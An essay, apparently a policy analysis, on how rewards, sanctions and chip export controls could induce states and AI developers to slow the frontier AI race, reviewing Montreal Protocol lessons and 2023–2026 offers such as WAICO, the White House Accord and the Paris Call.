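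The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the trade limits worked because they were both severe and believable. Imposing them was in members' own interest, since production would otherwise have moved to outsiders. The limits hurt outsiders more as membership grew. Once enough countries had joined, the rest did better by joining too, and members rarely had to carry out the threat. The protocol took effect only after at least 11 countries, representing two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so no country had to restrict its trade alone. In Barrett's account, the fund then made joining worthwhile for poorer countries that the trade limits alone would have left worse off.

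Three of the protocol's details would be useful in an AI agreement:

- The fund would not pay to convert factories built after July 1995, so nobody could build one just to be paid for closing it. An AI fund could likewise refuse to pay for stopping any frontier programme that began after a set date.
- Members could exempt a non-member from the trade limits if it proved that it was following the rules anyway.
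- Members considered banning products made with CFCs that no longer contained any, such as circuit boards, but decided in 1993 that this was impractical. A ban on goods designed with an outsider's AI would be just as hard to enforce, so trade limits should cover AI services and chips.

The ozone problem was easier in other ways. Companies were already developing substitutes, and Barrett cites American government estimates that cutting CFCs would bring the United States benefits of about $1.4 trillion, at a cost of $21 billion, even if no other country did the same. More importantly, the last country to make CFCs would not have gained power over the others. In an AI race, staying out can become more attractive as others join. Suppose winning is worth 500 to a state that has a 10% chance of winning while everyone races. By holding back, it gives up an expected value of 50. If its rivals pause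 and its chance rises to 40%, it gives up 200 by holding back. For Barrett's mechanism to work, penalties would have to grow faster than this gain from staying out.

### Rewards and sanctions in a simulated race

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, by Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), compares rewards with sanctions in a model where AI developers race in pairs and tend to copy whoever does best. Developers that skip safety precautions save money and move faster, but a disaster may wipe out everything they have gained.

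If the unsafe developer moves at speed 1.5, the outcome depends on the chance of disaster:

- Below 33%, the developers are better off as a group if they skip the precautions.
- Between 33% and 78%, they would be better off if all were safe, but they drift towards unsafe development because it wins races.
- Above 78%, they choose safety without any incentive.

In the model, a safe developer can slow down an unsafe rival or speed up another safe developer, but either action also slows the developer taking it. In the middle zone, sanctions work across a wider range of speed effects than rewards do. Sanctions can help even if they slow the punisher as much as the target, whereas a reward has to speed up the recipient by more than it slows the giver. If the recipient's gain exceeds the giver's loss by 0.5, the model's formula implies that developers who give rewards can compete successfully with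 unsafe ones once the chance of disaster exceeds about 67%, instead of 78%.

Rewards do less damage than sanctions if the danger turns out to be small. When the risk is below 33%, very effective sanctions suppress fast development that would have benefited everyone, but rewards do not. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when the risk is unknown and sanctions when it is clearly high.

Rewards have their own free-rider problem. A safe developer that accepts rewards without giving any always does better than one that gives them, so rewarders stay rare. Compulsory contributions to a common fund would avoid this.

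The model applies better to safety rules than to an agreement meant to slow everyone down, because its rewards make safe developers faster. In the model, a disaster ruins only the careless developer. If a disaster would instead ruin everyone, each developer would bear only part of the harm it risks, so the incentives would probably have to be stronger.

### Making chips the reward for membership

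Chips are a promising reward because members can withhold them from outsiders more easily than they can withhold knowledge. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a coalition in which a state that broke the common safety rules would risk expulsion and losing access to frontier hardware and software. The United States and its allies could enforce this because they account for more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips.

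Recipients would help design the benefits, which could include cash, subsidised access to models or computing capacity reserved for running them. O'Keefe warns that a recipient might leave the agreement and keep its chips and model weights. Providing cloud services and hosted access instead would prevent a departing recipient from keeping them.

Belfield (2024) describes a Secure Chips Agreement in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that would turn existing export controls into a reward for good conduct. An international agency would certify that a state supervised its frontier developers properly, and only certified states could import large numbers of the most advanced chips. A state that lost its certificate could regain it by complying again. The first step would be a registry of chip sales, which could start with reports from just six companies.

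Belfield argues that the threat would last because chips go out of date quickly, so a state can't stockpile enough to stay at the frontier. But the penalty acts slowly. If an expelled state has 10% of the world's AI compute and the world total doubles every six months, its share falls to 5% after six months and 2.5% after a year. In the meantime, the state can use all the compute it has to race. Members would therefore need to limit how much compute a state could accumulate before expulsion and how much it could buy afterwards.

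Like the nuclear treaty, the proposal would divide countries into haves and have-nots. Belfield thinks large chip importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent this. A certificate available to any state on the same terms would weaken this objection, but only if the chip-producing countries had to earn one too.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a "conditional AI safety treaty". Developers that trained models above a compute threshold would have to submit to audits, and governments would have to pause development if public AI safety institutes found an unacceptable risk. Because the pause would depend on evidence of danger, states might sign this treaty more readily than one that required a fixed halt.

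Scholefield and colleagues think benefit-sharing and trade are the most promising of the incentives they review. Benefits would attract countries that are not at the frontier. The trade incentive comes from an earlier proposal by Trager and colleagues, under which a state could be certified only if it restricted trade in AI products with uncertified states. Each new member would then increase the trade lost by states that stayed out, as under the Montreal Protocol. Scholefield and colleagues also cite a 2022 review which found that treaties had mostly failed to achieve their aims, but had done better when they dealt with trade or finance and had means of enforcement.

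The proposed treaty leaves enforcement to its member states. To be effective, it would need both the United States and China, the two countries that others would find hardest to punish. The trade incentive could help bring in a hundred smaller states, but the two main rivals might still stay out.

### What denial does to a follower

American chip controls withhold technology without offering a way to earn it back, and Chinese companies responded by using American chips in other countries' data centres. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes that route. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department office in charge of export controls, says the rule is meant to stop companies getting round existing restrictions.

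Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is roughly the power of 760 Nvidia H100 chips, a model from 2022, and linked data centres count together. Data centres that already provide such services have 90 days to get a licence. Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a licence, unless the buyer is American.

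The controls may slow Chinese developers considerably. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but one source said better American defences against distillation had contributed to a delay and the chip rule could push the release into 2027. These companies may have reasons to exaggerate or play down the damage, and nobody yet knows how strictly the United States will enforce the rule.

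Denial also gives Chinese companies a reason to rely less on American technology. In the same month, Z.AI released a 750-billion-parameter model that it says performs as well as models about three times the size. AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) reports that the three companies are moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese alternatives. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan, about $4.2 billion, on Nvidia chips in 2027, according to The News International's *China’s tech giants rewrite AI chip strategy as US restrictions mount* (2026).

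These orders give Chinese chipmakers money to expand, though they don't guarantee enough good chips. Huawei plans to launch two new AI chips in 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Huawei announced the chips in September, so the November rule did not prompt them. But years of earlier controls had given its customers a reason to look for a domestic supplier.

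American chips may therefore become a weaker incentive to join an agreement over time. Suppose full access to them is worth 100 to a country with no chips of its own, and the country would lose 70 through restraint. It would accept the trade. Once its own factories can meet 40% of its needs, access is worth only about 60, and it would refuse. If Washington wants to trade chips for restraint, it may have to do so before Chinese supply catches up.

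The controls are also a poor penalty for staying out of an agreement, because China is already subject to them. The November rule applies to companies based on where they are headquartered, not how they develop AI, so a Chinese promise of restraint would not exempt its companies unless the United States agreed to relax the controls in return. The Secure Chips Agreement would offer such an exchange, but this would also supply a rival with compute, so the United States would need to limit the number of chips and inspect their use.

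### When the leading state stays out

The United States could refuse to join, as it has refused or left other agreements. President Clinton signed the Convention on Biological Diversity in 1993, but the Senate has never voted to ratify it. American companies still have to obey the law in countries where they collect plants, but their own government has no treaty duty to check that they do. They can also use the free genetic databases, one of which the US government runs. The convention places no trade limits on non-members, and its Nagoya Protocol only requires members to "encourage" them to follow its rules. The United States therefore gets many of the benefits and faces almost no penalty.

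The United States left the World Health Organization (WHO) in January 2026. It had been WHO's largest donor, contributing about $1.3 billion in 2022 and 2023, and WHO cut its next two-year budget by about a fifth. It has since sought pathogen samples and data through separate agreements with African countries that receive American health aid. A powerful outsider can thus use separate deals to get what members meant to share on common terms. AI agreements should forbid members from making side deals that give an outsider the same benefits without the same duties.

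In a hypothetical example, the leading state would lose 300 by joining because it would give up a good chance of winning the race. If members-only benefits are worth 40 to it and the other states can impose penalties of 100 for staying out, joining would still leave it 160 worse off than staying out. A larger benefit package is unlikely to close that gap, since the leader already has the best models and would pay for most of the package itself.

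Other countries can put some pressure on the United States. The European Union, India and Japan could make access to their markets conditional on safety rules and a benefit-sharing contract. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could restrict chips or the machines that make them. But the United States could retaliate severely, because several of these countries rely on its military protection and the Dutch company ASML's chipmaking machines contain American components. Restricting market access is the more believable threat because regulators already do it. The EU's AI Act, for example, bars systems that break its rules from the European market.

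Members could also make it easier for the United States to take part without ratifying the treaty. Ratification needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, but Congress can pass an ordinary law with smaller majorities. Under a clause like the one in the Montreal Protocol, the United States could receive members' benefits if it adopted the same limits in its own law and let inspectors confirm that developers followed them. A later Congress could repeal that law, in which case the benefits should stop automatically.

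If the United States stayed out, China would have little reason to slow down. The agreement could make China's limits take effect only when the United States accepted equivalent ones, and lapse if the United States dropped them. Until then, the other countries could still share benefits and agree not to start frontier programmes, though the United States and China would keep racing.

### Penalties for breaking the terms

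Members also need penalties for a state that joins and then cheats. If cheating is worth 20 and inspectors have an even chance of catching it in time, the penalty has to cost the cheat more than 40. Members could choose from the following, in order of severity:

| Penalty | Who would have to apply it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public finding of a breach, with a deadline to correct it | The agreement's inspectors | Costs a determined cheat little |
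| Suspension of payments and voting rights | The board of the common fund | Hardly hurts a leader that pays into the fund |
| Suspension of hosted access | AI developers, on their governments' orders | The cheat can switch to free models |
| Ban on new chips and chipmaking machines | The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea | Installed chips keep working |
| Limits on trade in AI services and other goods | Customs officers and regulators in every member state | Members lose trade too |
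| Release of other members from their own limits | Each government | Restarts the race |
| Disabling the cheat's chips or attacking its data centres | Whoever holds the off switches, or armed forces | Could start a war |

The mildest penalties are easiest to apply, and the agreement could make them automatic. For example, if inspectors found a breach and the state did not correct it within 30 days, the fund would stop paying that state unless a large majority of members voted to continue. The accused state should have no vote. By contrast, the UN Security Council could order sanctions that bind every country, but either the United States or China could veto them.

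Money and penalties can also work together. In 1995, Russia told the other members of the Montreal Protocol that it couldn't stop making ozone-destroying chemicals on time. They restricted its exports of the chemicals and tied international aid to its progress. Donors then helped pay to close the factories, which stopped production at the end of 2000. This approach suits a government that wants to comply but lacks the money or control, such as one that discovers an illegal training run by a private company. Paying a government that had ordered the run itself would be dangerous, since others could cheat in the hope of similar payments.

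A chip ban is harder because a few exporters bear most of the cost. ASML made more than a third of its sales in China in 2024. Suppose a ban would cost the Netherlands 15 and the stronger agreement would bring it only 10. It would rather let others punish the cheating state, but would take part if the common fund paid it 6. An agreement could set aside this compensation in advance, so that members don't have to negotiate it while the cheating state is catching up.

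Releasing all members from their limits penalizes everyone. It may still be necessary if a major rival has secretly resumed frontier development, but it would be disproportionate to a late report or a breach by a small developer. Members could first relax only the limit that the violator had broken, and only by the same amount. If China exceeded its compute limit by 10%, the United States could exceed its own by 10% until inspectors confirmed that China was complying again. This would deny China an advantage while leaving the rest of the agreement in force.

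## Judging the offers that governments and companies have made

An offer that could slow the race would give a rival something it wants, require restraint in return and let each side check the other's compliance. Five questions help in judging the AI offers and pledges that governments and companies made between 2023 and the end of 2026. What does the giver provide, and to whom? Does the recipient have to limit its AI development in return? Are the rivals in the race among the parties? Can the giver withdraw the benefit? Does anyone check that the parties keep their commitments?

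### China's offer to developing countries

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. It is a statement of principles, including an equal right for every country to develop and use AI and a larger voice for developing countries. It opposes exclusive groups and technological monopolies that hold other countries back, a clear reference to American policy. It supports testing AI systems according to their risk, but promises no specific benefit and sets no limit on China's own development.

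China made a more concrete offer in 2026. In June, its foreign minister, Wang Yi, invited all countries to join a new cooperation organisation. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) describes cheap or free models as part of the pitch. In July, 29 countries from Asia, Africa, Latin America and Europe signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to *Fair access and shared benefits* (2026), an editorial in the state-run magazine Beijing Review. Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 places in training courses and seminars over five years, and offered 30 countries the use of MAZU, a Chinese AI system that warns of dangerous weather.

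The training pledge is small. If 130 developing countries shared the 1,000 places a year, each would get about eight. MAZU could be worth much more, because early flood warnings save lives. It also gives its users little help in building a rival to frontier AI, since it is a weather model. But if MAZU runs on Chinese servers, the Chinese government could switch it off in a dispute.

The free models are probably the most valuable part of the offer, but anyone can download them without joining WAICO, so joining adds little. Even a small benefit is reason enough to sign, though, because the announced terms don't require members to limit their AI development. The 29 signatures are therefore not evidence that these countries would accept such limits.

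### From American gifts to American exports

In September 2024, the US State Department and eight American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia, launched the Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI. They promised more than $100 million for access to models, computing credits, training and local datasets in developing countries. The partnership offered these benefits without requiring restraint in AI development.

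Under President Trump, the emphasis moved from gifts to sales. The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) presents the July 2025 plan as the start of "a new era of artificial intelligence dominance". The plan and its accompanying orders call for more exports of the American AI "stack" (chips, models and software sold together) and for tighter controls on some components, according to *White House AI Action Plan Seeks to Establish Dominance* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

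Allies have joined this effort. In the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the signatories plan to explore ways to "jointly export our AI stack" to partner countries. They also want to champion "a pro-growth regulatory environment", which is closer to the opposite of restraint. The Lithuanian government's copy of the *Pax Silica Declaration*, another joint text, covers secure supply chains for AI, including energy and critical minerals.

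At their summit in France in June 2026, G7 leaders discussed giving "trusted partners" access to leading American models, Stan reports. This would trade access for restraint if a country could earn the label by opening its data centres to inspectors or giving up a frontier programme. But China can't earn it by slowing down if "trusted" only means politically aligned.

### What the UN can offer

The UN has the widest membership but the least to give. In July 2026, it held the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. It also has a scientific panel on AI, and more than 20 countries, including China, have nominated centres for a network to train people and share expertise. Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026), a UN News report, says that Secretary-General António Guterres would soon recommend a Global Fund for AI. According to Al Jazeera, on 23 November he called on countries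 to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight.

The United States and China both belong to the UN, but China has shown more enthusiasm for a UN role in AI. Guterres made his July appeal in Shanghai, at the conference where Xi announced China's pledges. In September 2025, an American official told the Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to govern AI centrally. A global fund would also need contributors. The Cali Fund for genetic data had the UN's backing, but companies had no duty to pay into it, and it raised only $7,085.

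### Safety pledges without a speed limit

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence dates from 29 September 2026. President Trump signed it together with leaders of Nvidia, xAI, OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic. The title is less dramatic than it sounds, because Trump uses "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, point out. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should set up:

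1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved.

The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a path towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves questions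 unanswered.

The accord could make AI development safer without making it slower. Gan applies the model of competing labs to it and finds that each lab would gain as much from speeding up as it does without the accord, because it could still choose how much compute to use for capability research. If the audits led every lab to raise the share of its compute used for safety from 5% to 25%, the labs would put all the rest into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to 4%. The inputs are assumed, but the results show why audits can't replace a limit on speed.

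Slowing down one lab alone would also achieve much less than a common rule. If one of Gan's three labs cut its capability research to almost nothing, the other two would cut theirs only from 50% to 35% of their compute. The probability of catastrophe would fall to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as under a common rule.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. It opens by stating a shared interest in AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all" (Élysée, *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026). France, Canada, Bahrain, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands signed it (Nichols, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026), as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

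The signatories of the Paris Call promise outside testing where appropriate, shared alerts about serious incidents and ways to shut systems down. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the text is too weak. The text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. None of these promises would provide money to make AI "widely available".

AI companies continue to make new pledges. In early December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten points on "responsible development" that grew out of a meeting with King Charles, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

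### The offers side by side

| Offer | What it provides | Restraint in return | Racing rivals included | Can the giver withdraw it? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative (2023) | Principles, no specific benefit | None | China only | Nothing to withdraw | Nobody |
| WAICO and China's other 2026 pledges | Training and weather warnings for developing countries, free models for anyone | None announced | China, but not the United States | Yes, except weights already downloaded | No inspections announced |
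| US inclusivity partnership (2024) | Over $100 million in credits, training and data for developing countries | None | American companies only, as givers | Yes | No outside inspectors |
| US export drive (from 2025) | Chips, models and software for paying partners | None | China excluded | Cloud services and future sales only | US government, on who gets the chips |
| G7 "trusted partner" access (under discussion, 2026) | Leading American models for chosen countries | Not defined | Probably not China | Yes, if hosted | Not decided |
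| UN dialogue, panel and network (2026) | Advice, training and a voice for all members | None | Open to both powers | Difficult, since all members have a seat | Nobody yet |
| White House Accord (2026) | Safety controls and audits, no shared gains | No limit on speed | Leading American developers, none from China | Any company can stop | Auditors, with no duty to publish results |
| Paris Call (2026) | Testing, incident alerts and ways to shut systems down | No limit on speed | Some American developers, none from China | Any party can stop | Outside testers, where appropriate |

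None of these offers combines a benefit with a limit on development. China, the United States and the UN provide benefits without asking for a slowdown, while the White House Accord and the Paris Call include safety promises but no benefit for keeping them. The G7 talks are the only possible exception, because leaders could still attach conditions to access.

It is harder to show that the givers are competing for influence, because that is a claim about motives. American talk of "dominance" supports the claim, as does *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (Chen, 2026), which describes Beijing courting developing countries with training, infrastructure and a bid for more say over global rules. The choice of recipients also fits. A giver seeking restraint would make its largest offers to countries that could otherwise race, but China's pledges go mostly to countries that couldn't,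 and the American programmes exclude China. However, ordinary commerce and aid would produce much the same pattern, because free models bring Chinese companies users and American companies want export sales, whatever their governments intend.

Competition between the United States and China makes it harder for either to require limits on AI development in return for benefits. Suppose a country values an American package and a Chinese one at 50 each, and would lose 20 by accepting limits on its own AI development. If only the United States requires the limits, its package is worth 30 to the country, which takes the Chinese one instead. If both require them, the country accepts, because 30 is better than nothing. Nuclear suppliers faced the same problem in 1975, when West Germany agreed to sell nuclear technology to Brazil.

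The sums are also tiny compared with what winning the race could be worth. Anthropic's leaked share prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in a single funding round, as Basu notes. The $100 million for the inclusivity partnership is 0.005% of $2 trillion. Even if a rival could receive that money only by slowing down, the offer would not affect the race.

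### Why recipients are wary

The countries that receive these offers have their own complaints. Wiaterek and Snoeij argue that "sharing" can amount to dependence. They compare AI benefit-sharing to foreign aid that great powers use to win influence, but with fewer alternatives for the recipient, because middle-sized powers supply less of the world's AI than of its aid. A government that builds its health service on an American model, or its weather warnings on a Chinese one, has also aligned itself with the country that supplies the model.

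One 2025 proposal is for recipients to bargain together or be led by a strong country such as India, which was then OpenAI's second-largest market. India could demand access to frontier models as well as the means to develop its own. Developing its own would make India more independent, but it would also add a competitor to the race, which would make the others less willing to slow down. An agreement could offer India guaranteed access and help with narrower models instead, though India might reasonably ask why only the United States and China should keep frontier programmes.

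Conditions are unpopular too. At the Shanghai conference, Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, said that "governance is not about regulating at the very beginning", and that countries first had to be able to take part in the AI economy. The event's host was promoting the same message, but the concern is genuine. A country with a few small AI companies would lose nothing today from a limit on frontier training runs, but audits and licences for every model could put those companies out of business. Drafters can avoid much of the conflict by applying the limits only above a high compute threshold.

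Most of these countries also had no part in writing the rules. Six governments joined the Paris Call, and the G7 can decide who is trusted without consulting the countries it leaves out. WAICO has more members, but they joined an organisation that China designed. Guterres argues that "every nation needs a seat at the table", but as with the Pandemic Agreement, having a say in the rules does not guarantee that countries will receive benefits on time.

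The UN's scientific panel proposed a way for countries to depend less on these offers. In a brief on 22 November 2026, the day before a UN summit on AI safety in Barbados, it advised countries to start with the problem they want to solve. They can then use an existing AI system, adapt an open model or build their own. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports the panel's view that a country can adapt a language model at modest cost with an open model, rented compute and carefully chosen local data. The panel considers data the most reusable investment, though it attracts the least money. The panel also says the effect of frontier models on national productivity is still uncertain.

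This is good advice for many everyday uses. A health ministry that adapts an open model to local languages can keep running it even if the developer stops releasing new ones. But the ministry is only partly independent. If it rents computers, their owner can cut it off, and many of the best open models come from Chinese companies that could stop releasing them openly. An older model may also be a poor defence against attackers who use the newest ones, so a country might still want help from frontier AI with cybersecurity.

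The brief suggests that an agreement could offer countries outside the race money for data, skills and computing power, which would be cheaper and safer to provide than frontier weights. This would not change the contest between the United States and China.

### Whether these offers could lead to a bargain

There is a good case for the present offers as groundwork for a later agreement, since two earlier international bargains relied on organisations that already existed. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened eleven years before governments finished the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its inspectors then had a treaty to enforce. WHO's influenza laboratories had exchanged samples for almost 60 years before countries agreed what the providers should get in return.

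Some of what governments and companies are now building could be useful in the same way. Outside auditors working under the White House Accord will learn how to examine a frontier developer. Incident alerts under the Paris Call could give officials regular contacts before a crisis. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* reports that around 50 people took part in the Paris talks, including heads of government, laboratory leaders and researchers, and that President Macron said they supported independent public assessments of advanced models. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reports that Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027. That would matter because the United States and China are both members. A UN fund could eventually carry payments between countries, and the scientific panel could help judge whether a danger was serious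 enough to justify a pause.

The comparison with the nuclear agency is limited, however, because the Soviet Union belonged to it from the beginning and both rivals helped shape the inspections. By contrast, no Chinese developer has signed the White House Accord or the Paris Call, and the United States is not a founding member of WAICO. Organisations that each include only one rival may instead accustom countries to working within separate blocs.

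Secrecy is another obstacle. The accord does not require companies to publish their audit results, as Gan notes, so Beijing cannot tell whether an American developer passed. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, August 2026) describes a White House meeting meant to end confusion over how the government regulates frontier models, but the rules stayed private. China is unlikely to treat compliance with those rules as a concession if it can't read them.

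Weak first terms can also become permanent, as the plant treaty's did. The White House Accord does not rule out "laws or regulations", but a law that only repeated its four layers would still let every company develop AI as fast as it liked.

Trusted-partner access would be the easiest of these offers to use as a test of trading benefits for restraint. The G7 could publish the conditions and apply them to every country, including China. A partner might have to register its large data centres, admit inspectors and report any training run above a set size, and it would lose hosted access if it stopped complying. China would probably refuse at first, because hosted access is worth little to a country with strong models of its own. But smaller countries might accept, and inspecting them would show what such checks cost and whether they work before anyone asked the two leading powers to rely on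 them.
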